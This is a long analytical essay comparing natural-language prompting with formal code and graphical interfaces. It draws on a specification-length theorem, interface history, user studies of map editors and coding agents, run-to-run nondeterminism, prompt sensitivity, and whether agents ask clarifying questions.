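The whenwords description is longer than the program it produces. *Coding is over. But the specs still need to be written*, on classy.dk, describes asking Claude to build the library. The result was 250 lines of Python, half as many as in the description. Symphony's specification, by contrast, is only a sixth as long as OpenAI's own version of the program. English can thus be longer or shorter than code. In a paper presented at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend offer a theory of when each happens.

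They start from the relationship between what people say and what they mean, which they arrange as a ladder with four rungs:

- Overspecification gives more information than necessary, as in "a cat, not a dog". The extra words can prevent a misunderstanding.
- Full specification states every relevant detail. Code does this, and so do the exact red, green and blue values of a color.
- Pragmatic underspecification leaves out details that the speaker cares about and expects the listener to infer. Someone who asks for "professional styling" will be unhappy with purple text on a green background.
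- Indifferent underspecification leaves out details that the speaker really doesn't care about, as in "use any reasonable color scheme".

People leave details for the listener to infer for different reasons. They may have a definite result in mind, or they may trust the listener's judgment, like a manager who tells an engineer to handle a software release. They may also discover a preference only when a result violates it, which makes it hard for them to know which case applies to them. *Being a Long Prompter* (2026), from PLSE, a programming-languages group at the University of Washington, suggests a test. If you left the design out of your prompt and then complain that it is ugly, you did care about it.

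### The theorem, one symbol at a time

Wagner and colleagues measure information in bits. One bit is the information needed to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Y is the output the user has in mind, such as a particular chart.

H(Y), the entropy of the output Y, is the average number of bits needed to pick it out from all the possible outputs. If a program can draw 1,024 different charts and all are equally likely, H(Y) is 10, because ten yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any one of them.

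The task specificity, σ, is the smallest amount of information that the result must share with Y to be acceptable almost every time. If the 1,024 charts are equally likely and 64 of them would do, then:

σ = log₂(1024 / 64) = 4 bits

If any chart will do, σ is 0. If only one will do, σ equals H(Y), its highest possible value.

The translation gap, Δ, is the extra cost of describing something in a language that has to serve every other purpose as well. Imagine a control panel with four buttons that people press equally often. Choosing one takes 2 bits. A general language has to leave room for everything else people talk about, so suppose it gives each of the four choices a probability of only 1/64. Naming one then takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits, and the gap is 4. In general:

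Δ = Σ p(y) log₂(p(y) / q(y))

Here p(y) is how likely an output is in its own field, q(y) is how likely it is in natural language, and the sum covers all possible outputs. The two likelihoods can differ. For example, most bananas in pictures are yellow, but people seldom write "yellow banana" because readers already assume the color. Wagner and colleagues also prove that the average gap grows as the fields a language must serve become more different from each other.

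The redundancy, R, is how much longer a formal text is than the minimum of H(Y) bits. Keywords, brackets and names that a reader could have guessed add to it.

The proof compares two routes to a result. On the natural-language route, the user turns Y into a task T, the set of results she would accept, and writes a description U of that task, from which a model generates the output Ŷ. On the formal route, she writes Y directly. The argument then takes five steps:

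1. Each stage of the natural-language route depends only on the stage before it, so information about Y can get lost along the way but cannot increase. In symbols, I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; U) ≤ I(Y; T) ≤ H(Y), where I is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another.
2. An acceptable output needs at least σ bits about Y. The description must therefore contain at least σ bits about Y.
3. Putting this information into natural language adds the translation gap, so the description has a length of at least σ + Δ.
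4. A formal text fixes every detail of Y, whether or not the task requires it. Its average length is H(Y) + R.
5. Words can be shorter only if σ + Δ is less than H(Y) + R. Rearranged, this means that σ must be below the crossover point, σ* = H(Y) + R − Δ.

Suppose H(Y) is 1,000 bits, R is 200 and Δ is 400. The formal text then takes 1,200 bits, and the crossover point is 1,000 + 200 − 400 = 800. A task that needs 900 bits takes at least 1,300 in words, so words cannot be shorter than the formal text. A task that needs 300 bits takes at least 700 in words, so words may be shorter, but 700 is only a minimum, and a rambling request could still take more than 1,200.

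Wagner and colleagues use an image of 250 by 250 pixels to show how much text high specificity requires. The image has 62,500 pixels, each with three color values of 8 bits, for a total of 1.5 million bits. A character from an alphabet of 32 carries 5 bits, so a text that can single out any possible image needs about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a novel.

Nearly all of those possible images look like static, and people want only a tiny fraction of them, as Wagner and colleagues acknowledge. An uncompressed image file also takes 1.5 million bits, so the calculation shows that an exact image contains a lot of information however one describes it, not that words are longer than a formal description. Photography is practical because the camera records that information and nobody has to type it.

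### Where the theorem is weak

The third step of the proof has a flaw. If any output will do, σ is 0 and the user need not specify anything, but the formula still requires a description of at least Δ bits. The gap measures the extra bits needed to describe a complete output, so a partial description should require only part of it. A simple repair is to add the gap in proportion, so that specifying 30 percent of the information adds 30 percent of the gap. In the example, the task that needs 300 bits then takes at least 420 in words instead of 700, and the one that needs 900 takes at least 1,260, still more than the formal text. The crossover point moves from 800 to about 857 but doesn't disappear, because the whole gap still applies when the user specifies everything.

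A more serious problem is that R may be larger than Δ. With R at 500 instead of 200, the crossover point in the original formula is 1,100 bits. But no task can need more than the 1,000 bits of H(Y), so no task would be specific enough to rule out words. Wagner and colleagues state this condition. They expect specialized languages to suit their own fields better than English does, which is plausible, but they don't measure R or Δ for any programming language.

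Code is repetitive. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports that simple statistical models need 3 to 4 fewer bits per token for Java than for English, which makes Java 8 to 16 times more predictable. Syntax explains only part of this. Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, still found Java more repetitive after allowing for syntax in several ways, and concluded that the repetition is partly the programmers' choice.

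Language models can predict even more of it. Nardone and Ferragina (2026), in *LLM-based Source Code Compression via Thresholded Symbol Ranking*, tested 30 fairly small models on code in six programming languages. For most of the models, the top prediction for the next token was right about 70 to 80 percent of the time. Those figures are probably somewhat high, because some of the models had been trained on the collection the files came from. Still, a token that a model can predict adds length to a program but very little information, so R could easily be large.

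The same predictability also supports the other side of the argument. If an editor fills in the tokens it can predict, the programmer has less to type. With a good completion tool, R may therefore be small even in a wordy language like Java, although the programmer is then writing formal code with the help of a language model.

Wagner and colleagues say that the gap persists however capable models become, but users can shrink it by agreeing on terms and building up shared context. "Undo everything I changed today" can restore one exact version of a huge program, because the computer has kept the earlier version. A shop's staff may agree that "inactive" means no orders for 90 days, and can then use that word in place of a sentence. Each agreed definition also makes users' English a little more like the well-defined system that Dijkstra thought people would have to invent.

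An experiment on prompt length partly fits the theory. In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) gave models the same programming problems with descriptions of different lengths. Given only the function's name and inputs, a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder solved 28 percent of the HumanEval problems. It solved 80 percent with summaries of up to 50 words and 86 percent with summaries of up to 100. On harder problems, which required programs that run on several processor cores at once, it needed summaries of up to 200 words to reach 80 percent, and it solved 97 percent with the fullest descriptions.

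The high final score is partly due to the study's design. Zi and colleagues gave another model the correct solutions and had it write the fullest descriptions, then revised those that didn't work well enough for this same Qwen model. Larger models also needed less detail than smaller ones to do equally well. Some of the extra words therefore made up for gaps in a model's programming knowledge and had little to do with what the user wanted. Today's much stronger models should need fewer words of that kind, but they still need a source for the user's own requirements.

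### Length, effort and second attempts

Even an accurate count of bits would leave out much of what people care about. The theorem has no term, for example, for the effort of learning a formal language. In the example, the formal text saves at least 100 bits on a task that needs 900. If learning the notation takes as much effort as writing 20,000 bits, the user may need up to 200 such tasks to recover that effort. Wagner and colleagues reply that the effort of learning may raise the crossover point but should not eliminate it. They are probably right about professional programmers, but the shorter length of SQL hardly matters to a shop owner who needs one program in her life.

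Some bits are also easier to produce than others. The University of Washington post describes how its writer dictates long, repetitive prompts, because speaking is faster than typing, and has an agent turn them into an engineering guide of 500 lines or more. The writer then revises the guide until it is right, and finds it quicker to read than code. Someone who works this way may prefer 1,300 spoken bits to 1,200 typed ones.

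The theorem also assumes that the user succeeds at the first attempt. Wagner and colleagues note that misunderstandings and newly discovered preferences lead to retries, which make plain language take more effort and lower the crossover point. But programmers need retries too. The proof assumes that they get from intention to finished output without any bugs, and few have ever worked that way. A fair comparison would count both debugging and repeated prompting, and it could favor either side.

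The argument that survives is narrower than the paper's title, which asserts that natural language should not fully replace formal languages. A user who cares about nearly every detail has to get that information to the computer somehow, and even a perfect model cannot infer arbitrary choices that exist only in her head. If a notation fits the subject well and she already knows it, plain language will probably take her longer. The theorem doesn't settle the question for everyday code, because nobody has shown that the translation gap exceeds the redundancy. Dijkstra's argument about hidden nonsense doesn't depend on length, so it holds even where English is shorter.

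### Using both

Wagner and colleagues reject the view that code generators do more harm than good as firmly as they reject the view that formal languages will become obsolete. They favor hybrid systems, in which people can use words for some parts of a task and formal notation or direct editing for others, because those parts usually differ in specificity. In a customer report, the owner could describe the layout in a sentence and write the definition of an active customer as a formula. Someone who wants a portrait could ask for a professional look in words and sketch where the face should go.

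Stack Overflow's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* (2026) gives similar advice on practical grounds. It argues from the total effort a job takes, including the time people spend reviewing the result. Without a specification, reviewers have to guess what the program was supposed to do, but a complete formal specification takes a lot of work to write. For most work with agents, the option that takes the least effort overall is in between, with some structure, some examples and some tests that a computer can run.

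Ziegler and colleagues asked 18 participants, mostly data journalists, to make interactive maps with three tools. One tool accepted only prompts, another accepted only clicks and slider movements, and the third accepted both. With the third tool, participants made only 6.14 percent of their edits by typing a request.

The on-screen controls showed participants what they could change, so they didn't have to work out how to describe it. Making one small change at a time also helped them see whether each change was right and which part of the code it affected. They used words mostly for repetitive edits or when they couldn't find the right control. The result may not apply to other kinds of software, since a map editor's designers can provide controls for most of what a map-maker wants to change. Participants also had little need to write formal notation, because the tool wrote it whether they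 typed a request or used a control.

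## Whether stating an outcome is a new kind of interface

The people who made maps with Ziegler's combined tool mostly clicked, even though they could have typed. Yet many people expect typed requests to become the normal way of using a computer. Half a year after ChatGPT came out, the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen argued in *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years* (2023) that generative AI had introduced the third kind of user interface in the history of computing.

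### Batches, commands and outcomes

In batch processing, which began around 1945, users handed over a complete set of instructions, often as a deck of punched cards, and picked up the printout the next morning. One small error could ruin the run, so getting a batch right often took days. Around 1964, time-sharing let several people use one computer at once, and commands replaced batches. Users give a command, look at the result and decide what to do next, so they don't need a finished plan at the start. Clicking an icon also counts as a command.

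Nielsen calls the new kind "intent-based outcome specification". The user describes a result, and the computer works out the steps. His example is a science-fiction cover showing a cowboy dressed as an astronaut under two red moons. Two years earlier, an illustrator would have needed hundreds of Photoshop commands to make it. Microsoft's Bing Image Creator gave him four versions in a few seconds. Nielsen wrote that this "completely reverses the locus of control", since the user no longer chooses the steps. He disliked the space suits in his pictures, and he noted that a result is harder to correct when the user doesn't know how the computer reached it.

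Nielsen's later essay *Intent by Discovery* describes the user as a supervisor, more like a person managing a chauffeur than a person driving. A usable request then needs constraints and a limit on what the system may do by itself, as well as an outcome. If a shop owner asks an agent to order packaging, the outcome might be enough boxes for December, the constraint a budget of $300, and the limit that the agent can fill the basket but not pay.

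In the same essay, Nielsen notes that some agents now work for hours before they deliver anything, and he compares the wait to batch processing. The user may return to find that the agent misread the request at the start. He recommends that a slow agent ask its questions first, state a time and cost limit, and show partial results along the way. The stages in the history of interfaces therefore overlap when someone uses such an agent, because the user states an outcome, waits as if for a batch, and then corrects the result in turns, as with commands.

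### Older tools that accept an outcome

People were stating outcomes long before ChatGPT. SQL dates from the 1970s, and the query for the shop's inactive customers describes only a set of people. A database component called the query planner determines which table to open first and whether to use an index, and it may choose a different method next month when the tables have grown. By Nielsen's definition, anyone who writes SQL has specified an outcome and given up control of the steps.

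Web search fits the definition too. The user types a few words, and the search engine determines which pages to show and in what order. Nielsen uses search to predict that "prompt engineers" will lose their jobs, as the trained specialists who searched medical and legal databases for other people did once Google let anybody search. The comparison is an equally good reason to doubt that outcome specification began with generative AI.

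The older tools lacked range. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman explained why in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (1985). A designer can make a language easier to use by building in the concepts of one subject, so that users have less to translate. But the closer the language comes to that subject, the less it can express about anything else. SQL is good for querying tables but useless for drawing a poster. A search engine accepts any words, but it can only return pages that already exist.

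Language models avoid much of this trade-off. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, contrast them with earlier natural-language interfaces, which each served one function, such as finding the nearest coffee shop. Users can ask a model for things no developer planned, in a few vague words or several precise pages.

Nielsen's emphasis on steps obscures another difference between a query planner and a language model. A query planner chooses how to find the customers, but not which customers count. A language model given the owner's English question also settles part of the outcome, as with the order on March 10, so the owner has handed over some decisions about what she wants. She can take them back with a more detailed prompt, or even dictate the steps, so the new interface allows users to state outcomes but doesn't require it.

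### The debate of 1997

Researchers were already debating in the 1990s whether people should hand over such decisions. Ben Shneiderman, who coined the term "direct manipulation", argued for visible objects and controls. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab argued for software agents that act on a user's behalf. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) covers their debates at two conferences early that year.

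Shneiderman wanted users to understand the display, predict what their actions would do and take responsibility for them. One of his demonstrations plotted the records of 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until a decision on their treatment. The rules allowed 25 days, but many cases took far longer. The chart also contained strange lines of dots, which his team first took for a bug. Clicking on the dots showed that the lines were police raids, since all the cases came from one county on one day, with the same drug charge.

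Nobody could have asked for that pattern, because nobody suspected it was there. Shneiderman doubted that a programmer could build an agent to anticipate everything a person would notice by looking. That objection is weaker now that a user can ask a model to look for anything unusual in a file. But she then relies on the model's criteria for what is unusual instead of judging for herself from the chart.

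Maes replied that computers were becoming too complicated, and their new users too inexperienced, for people to do everything by hand. One of her agents sold used goods. A student could have it offer a U2 album for $12, accept no less than $9, and hold out for a high price until the two months were almost over. These instructions contain everything Nielsen would later require of a request, and the agent ran before language models existed. Most of her agents did not use natural language. Delegating the steps is therefore a separate choice from using natural language, though chatbots combine the two.

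Shneiderman regarded natural language as a failed experiment. Commercial products that answered questions about databases or operated spreadsheets in English, such as Symantec's Q&A and Lotus HAL, had disappeared. He also argued that speaking a command uses more working memory than pointing does. The disappearance of those products is weak evidence about today's models, which accept far more English. His concern about control remains more relevant. Maes had cited Shneiderman's autofocus camera as a kind of agent, and a colleague used that camera to photograph the debate. Most of the pictures were blurred because the colleague didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in the center. Shneiderman concluded that people need some knowledge to use even a helpful agent.

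Maes called agents complementary to buttons and sliders and thought that users must be able to bypass an agent. But she said there are some jobs people don't want to do. For example, she wouldn't repair her car's engine even if it had a perfect interface for repairs. Shneiderman accepted clever software "below the table" if the controls above it stayed predictable.

They were also talking about different work. Maes said she had chosen tasks in which a mistake, such as recommending the wrong web page, does little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that always did the right thing. Her case for delegation therefore does not necessarily cover an agent that changes a company's software or spends its money.

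### Knowing what to ask for

Hutchins and colleagues supplied the terms designers still use to discuss these problems. The gulf of execution is the gap between what a person wants and the actions the computer accepts. It is wide for someone with a folder of holiday photos and no knowledge of Python. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the computer shows and what the person needs to know to judge the result. If an operator wants a tank to fill at a certain speed but has only a meter for the water level, she has to watch the meter and work out the speed herself. Displaying the speed would narrow the gulf.

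Direct manipulation narrows both gulfs by putting the objects of interest on the screen, where they respond immediately. Hutchins and colleagues also saw limits, such as its poor fit for repetitive work, and expected conventional programming languages to survive.

A language model nearly closes the gulf of execution, because the user only has to write down what she wants. Subramonyam and colleagues argue that this exposes an earlier difficulty, which they call the gulf of envisioning. Standard accounts of interaction assumed that users could form a clear intention, but someone who types "Write a toast for Taylor" may not have decided whether the toast should be funny, how long it should last, or whether to mention Taylor's golf.

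They divide the difficulty into three gaps. The capability gap is not knowing how to define the task so that the model can do it. A request to cut two pages to one, for instance, leaves open what matters enough to keep. The instruction gap is not knowing which words will produce the right result. The intentionality gap appears when the toast comes back. The user has skipped the planning she would have done to write it herself, so she has no clear standard for judging it. She may settle for a generic toast, or polish the first draft without considering a different one.

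The instruction gap probably depends most on the quality of the model. Better models won't give the user an opinion about Taylor's toast, although they can ask her for one. A conventional interface doesn't supply opinions either. Hutchins and colleagues pointed out that direct manipulation doesn't help a person who doesn't understand the task. But a blank page in a word processor at least forces her to think about the task before any text appears. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that the interface prompt some of that thinking with templates and questions, such as who the audience is. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also lists direct manipulation among the ways to narrow the gulf.

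Nielsen raised another objection to his own paradigm in *The Articulation Barrier*, arguing that many people don't write well enough to say what they want. His evidence came from reading tests that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gave to almost a quarter of a million adults between 2012 and 2017. In most rich countries, about half could pick out facts and make simple inferences but could not put together the meaning of a longer text. The share was about a quarter in Japan and over 85 percent in Chile, Mexico and Türkiye. He concluded that half the population of rich countries could not use ChatGPT well, and guessed that only about 10 percent could make advanced use of it.

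Those last figures go well beyond the data. Nielsen found no large international studies of writing and assumed that people write less well than they read. But a person who struggles with a long article may easily ask for a recipe without eggs, and ask again if the first one is wrong. She can also speak instead of writing. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) note in *Delegating or Doing?* that chatbots have drawn hundreds of millions of users. That rules out a barrier to basic use on the scale Nielsen feared, but people may still struggle to use chatbots well.

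A different version of his argument holds even for skilled writers, because some things, such as the exact curve of a vase, are hard to put into words. People recognize what they want more easily than they describe it, which has always been an advantage of menus and is why Nielsen recommends galleries in which users pick a style they like.

### Maps made by clicking, typing or both

The experiment by Ziegler and colleagues is the most detailed test of these arguments so far. Twelve of the 18 participants were professional data journalists, and the others were students and researchers. Half of the participants were experts in JavaScript, the language the maps run in, and half had little or no experience with it. All 18 had used mapping or drawing software.

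Each participant used three tools, in varying order. One was cartokit, a map editor that has buttons, menus and sliders and writes the JavaScript. Another was the same editor with a box for typed requests, which GPT-5 turned into edits. The third was the web version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, also with GPT-5. With each tool, participants had 30 minutes to reproduce a different map from *The Washington Post*. They received a picture of the map, the data and brief instructions, and the finished code had to run in a separate online editor.

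| | Clicking only | Clicking and typing | Typing only (Copilot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the map | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Median time | 5 min 17 s | 7 min 11 s | over 30 min |
| Workload, from 0 to 20 | 4.33 | 4.86 | 10.02 |

Adding the text box made no clear difference to the workload scores, which are averages of participants' own ratings of effort, frustration and similar burdens. The comparison of times is uncertain enough that the text box may not have slowed people down either. A second task, in which participants spent ten minutes making any map they liked, produced almost the same workload scores.

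With Copilot, people tended to ask for a whole map at once, and a single request could undo earlier progress. One expert had both datasets on the map when a prompt about sizes and colors produced a program that ran out of memory. The expert's next, simpler prompt left only the legend on the screen. More than half of the participants at some point got code from Copilot that displayed nothing. Those with little programming experience had no way to identify the fault, so they could only report that the map was missing.

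In the combined tool, participants made 2,946 edits over both tasks, 181 of them through prompts. The paper emphasizes this share, 6.14 percent, which understates the prompts' contribution because an edit can be as small as one color change. The 181 edits came from 55 prompts, and one prompt could replace a tedious series of clicks. One participant, for example, asked for color boundaries at "integer values in 10 percentage-point increments moving away from zero" instead of entering each number.

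Participants also prompted the model to copy the style of one map layer to another, or to attempt analyses the editor had no button for. They often used the controls to check and repair the model's work, but this didn't catch every error. One expert asked for a map of the Democratic lead and didn't notice that GPT-5 had mapped the total number of votes, because the result looked plausible.

The share of prompts was low partly because the feature was unreliable. Ten of the 18 gave up on the text box after it returned an error, timed out or did something they hadn't wanted. One said that people decide whether to try again based on their first attempt. Others never needed the text box because they could already see how to make the change by hand.

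The tools differed in more than whether people clicked or typed, so the results don't establish that clicking is better. Cartokit is specialized for maps and permits only edits that leave a working program, whereas Copilot could write any program, including broken ones. The study did not include a prompt-only version of cartokit, which would have separated the effect of typing from the effect of the specialized tool. The participants' background also favored a graphical editor, and 18 people are too few to support firm conclusions about other professions.

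Ziegler and colleagues suspect that people learned how to prompt by first clicking through the map editor. Many who had already used the editor organized their Copilot requests around its categories, such as the type of layer and the data behind the colors. The wording of these requests is better evidence than the completion results. Three of the four less experienced programmers who finished with Copilot had used the editor before, but this is weak evidence on its own because the study had two thirds of all participants use Copilot after at least one version of the editor.

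### Comparisons with agents

Newer coding agents can test the maps they make, which Copilot's web version did not do. In July 2026, Ziegler and colleagues gave the same three tasks to Claude Code, running Opus 4.8. It completed two maps without help, in 6 minutes 36 seconds and 11 minutes 30 seconds. The third took 20 minutes 36 seconds and two corrections from a researcher, because the agent's screenshots did not show the map well enough for it to detect its mistakes.

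That is a great improvement on people working with Copilot, though the times exclude writing the task description, which the researchers had already done. But a person can do something else while an agent works. Ziegler and colleagues predict that a new study would repeat their findings if people could do its tasks with any of the tools, but no tool could do them alone. They may well be right, but that condition excludes the jobs for which delegation is most useful.

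In their experiment, Dizon and colleagues gave 73 undergraduates 16 simpler tasks in a website's management system, such as editing a post or deleting a user. One group used only the pages and forms. A second group also had a chat assistant that could perform the actions, and a third had both but was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. The assistant reduced clicking, scrolling and moving between pages, but the tasks took about as long. Writing requests and waiting for responses probably used up the time saved on clicks.

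The students were about as willing to let the assistant delete something as to let it look something up, but they had little to lose, because the researchers had built the website for the experiment. Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant, far more than differences between tasks. In *Direct manipulation*, a passage from a retrospective on the Xerox Star, an early computer with icons, Johnson and Roberts wondered whether users would come to prefer tools or assistants. These results suggest that the answer varies from person to person.

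In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) had 20 people make four simulated factory decisions with a chat agent and with a dashboard of charts. The agent gave more direct access to particular facts, while the dashboard remained useful for seeing the whole situation and checking answers. Eighteen of the 20 had studied computer science, and the researchers call the study exploratory. Still, the finding about the dashboard fits Shneiderman's chart of young offenders, which was valuable because it showed everything at once.

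If speed is the only measure, delegating the whole task can be clearly better. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) tested a tool that guides people through complicated software by changing what is on the screen. People using the tool finished in about 182 seconds on average, compared with 242 seconds for people with a chat assistant. An agent that did the tasks by itself was faster than either group.

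### Controls that a model makes on request

A model can also produce the controls. If the shop owner asks for a chart of her sales, the model could include a slider for the number of months and a menu of products. She could then explore the figures without writing another prompt, and the controls would show her some of what she could change.

Research prototypes already do part of this. Ziegler and colleagues describe one, DynaVis, that responds to a request about a chart with new controls for the chart's properties. The model fills in templates that the developers wrote in advance, and another program then analyzes the resulting code. Nielsen predicts that such controls will appear when a user needs them and disappear afterwards, but the comparisons with agents described above did not test this.

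People can learn to use permanent controls by habit, but a temporary one, such as a slider that exists for one afternoon, disappears too soon for that. Hutchins and colleagues quote an expert user of a text editor who only had to think of deleting a word to press the right two keys.

Nielsen also imagines a user dragging a wall in a floor plan, and the model inferring that she wants more open space and adjusting the lighting to match. That would save work when the guess is right. But people can trust a drag because it moves the wall and does nothing else. If it also changes the lighting, the user has to check the rest of the plan after every drag, and she loses the predictability that Shneiderman was defending.

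Cartokit avoids this by giving prompts and controls the same list of possible edits. Anything the model changes shows up in the menus and sliders, where the user can inspect and undo it. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that if the model could rewrite the program freely, the controls would gradually stop matching the map. But the shared list also limits which requests the editor can carry out. Participants asked it to combine two datasets, a routine job for a general coding agent, but no sequence of its edits could do that.

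## Whether ambiguity is a defect or a saving

Both sides of the debate about instructing computers in plain language accept that a typed request nearly always leaves something out, unlike a slider in a map editor, which has an exact position. Dijkstra thought vague wording hides errors, while Brooker and Syme think people have less work to do when they can leave things unsaid.

People use "ambiguity" for three different problems, which muddles the argument. The shop owner's question "Which customers have not ordered since March?" is ambiguous in the strict sense because it has two readings, which differ on orders like the one on March 10. If she asks instead who has been inactive since March, meaning exactly the same thing, and gets a different list, the model is sensitive to wording. If she repeats the original question a minute later and a name is missing from the list, the result is not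 repeatable. Only the first problem lies in the request itself, since the other two come from the model and the computers that run it.

### Ten open choices

Suppose the owner types "Email a discount code to everyone who hasn't ordered since March." Besides what "since March" means, a program must specify whether canceled orders count, whether people who have never ordered get the email, whether the code expires, and so on. If there are ten such choices with two options each, the request fits 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different programs.

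If the owner cares about all ten choices, only one of those programs is right. A model that matches her preference on each choice 95 percent of the time gets all ten right with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, if its guesses are independent. At 99 percent per choice, the figure is about 90 percent. But a model that has understood the owner's goal will probably get several choices right together, which would raise the 60 percent figure to between 60 and 95 percent.

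A question that settles one of the ten choices raises the 60 percent only to 63. But the choices are rarely equally uncertain. If the model is 99 percent sure of nine of them and 50 percent sure of the tenth, such as whether the code works on sale items, it has a 46 percent chance of getting everything right. Asking about sale items doubles that to 91 percent, while asking about any other choice leaves it at 46.

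The calculation also changes if the owner doesn't mind how six of the choices turn out. Then 64 of the 1,024 programs will suit her, and the model has to get only four choices right. If it gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it will get all four right 81 percent of the time. She has avoided six decisions, and Wagner and colleagues build their crossover theorem on savings of this kind. But her sentence is the same whether she cares about four of the choices or all ten.

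Whether the model should ask also depends on how serious a mistake would be. If a wrong guess takes an hour to find and repair, a 5 percent risk of one loses three minutes on average, so a question she can answer in ten seconds is worth asking. If she would see the mistake immediately and the model could fix it in a minute, the same risk loses only three seconds on average, and the question wastes her time. Nobody can take back an email to four hundred customers, so a few questions are justified here.

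### The same words on a second run

Some variation between runs is intentional and comes from sampling. Runs can still differ at a temperature of 0, which turns sampling off, because computers round the results of their sums. Rounding can make the total depend on the order of addition. A computer that kept only three digits would get 100 if it added 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, because each 0.4 would be rounded away. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 101. The chips that run language models split long sums among many small processors, and the split can depend on how many other requests they are handling.

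The differences are tiny, but they can decide which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, notes that everything after that token may then differ.

Variation between runs affects agents more, because a different command leads them to different files. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of their coding agents ten times on the same problems. At temperature 0, an agent using the model Qwen3-32B solved 19.8 percent of them in its worst run and 25.2 percent in its best. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), single runs in that study differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and attempts at the same task diverged within their early tokens. Averages hide some of the variation. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a model attempted 980 web-development tasks twice at temperature 0, and 113 passed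 in one run and failed in the other.

Many differences between runs are harmless. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different programs in each experiment at temperature 0, but all were correct and differed only in details like variable names and comments. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 did the same job three times and succeeded at a rate close to 96 percent each time. Models seem to vary mostly in style on tasks they can do easily, and in whether they succeed on tasks near their limit, so better models should reduce this problem.

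Engineers can remove much of the remaining variation between runs. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) suggests storing a model's responses and reusing them, or running an open model under controlled conditions. But if the runs differ because the request can be read in more than one way, storing one response only hides the ambiguity from the program's owner.

### The same meaning in other words

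Early chatbots could be very sensitive to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a test of Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 Meta model, which scored 9.38 percent with the worst prompt and 45 points higher with the best. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrasing a function's description changed the code GitHub Copilot generated in nearly half of cases. Rewording can also help. The same paper describes programs that became correct when the new prompt named the function, because the model rewrote the code from scratch and removed an unrelated bug in the process.

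Researchers disagree about how much of this sensitivity is real. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and concluded that much of it came from the grading. For instance, a grader that looks for the exact text "Answer: B" will fail a model that writes "the second option is correct". *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that changes that preserve a prompt's meaning can cut average performance by up to about 21 percent, and that frontier models have the same kind of weakness as smaller ones. In its tests, though, typing errors lowered one frontier model's score by only about 2 percent (Claude Opus 4.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge).

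The two positions are compatible if the problem is shrinking but not disappearing. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) suggests that it is. It found less sensitivity in larger models and in models with further training, but still some in all of them. Sensitivity also depends on how the prompt changes. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that a model may handle paraphrases well but still make errors when someone reorders the answer options.

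Users learn to work around the problem. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) compared 132,000 prompt variations and found that the most stable ones used technical terms from the field and direct commands. In *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) studied series of prompts that users of the image generator Midjourney revised after seeing the pictures. The prompts grew longer and more alike in style. The researchers found initial evidence that this happened because users noticed details they had forgotten to mention and picked up wording that the model responded to. Wagner and colleagues give "4k" and "artstation" (a website for artists) as examples of magic words that improved pictures regardless of their meaning.

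Adding "with green eyes" to a prompt about a cat removes an ambiguity, while adding "artstation" works around a quirk of the model. Newer systems have probably reduced the need for words like "artstation". When ChatGPT wrote the prompts for DALL·E 3, for example, the software could supply such words, but users still have to say that they want green eyes. The Midjourney data are too old to show whether people's prompts have become plainer as a result.

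### Whether agents ask or guess

Even a model that handles every paraphrase perfectly has to guess or ask whether a discount applies to sale items if the instruction doesn't say. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on vague summaries that GPT-4o wrote of the 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified. A simulated user with the full report could answer questions, but by default the agents asked none. When the prompt forced them to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the score it got with the full reports, and Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 54 percent of its own.

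Requiring an agent to ask questions is a nuisance when the request is already clear. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, therefore let the agent decide whether to ask. In each of 300 coding and database tasks, annotators removed three to five pieces of information or made them vague. One task is to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of racing data, with no time limit given for "quick". Most of the gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work, and a simulated colleague answers only questions about a real gap.

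In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps and GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14 percent. An agent must close every gap to solve a task, so its chance of success falls with each additional gap, as in the discount code example. An agent that independently finds each of four gaps 61 percent of the time finds all four only 14 percent of the time. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model by rewarding it for good questions. It then asked better questions and solved more tasks, so the failure to ask is at least partly due to training.

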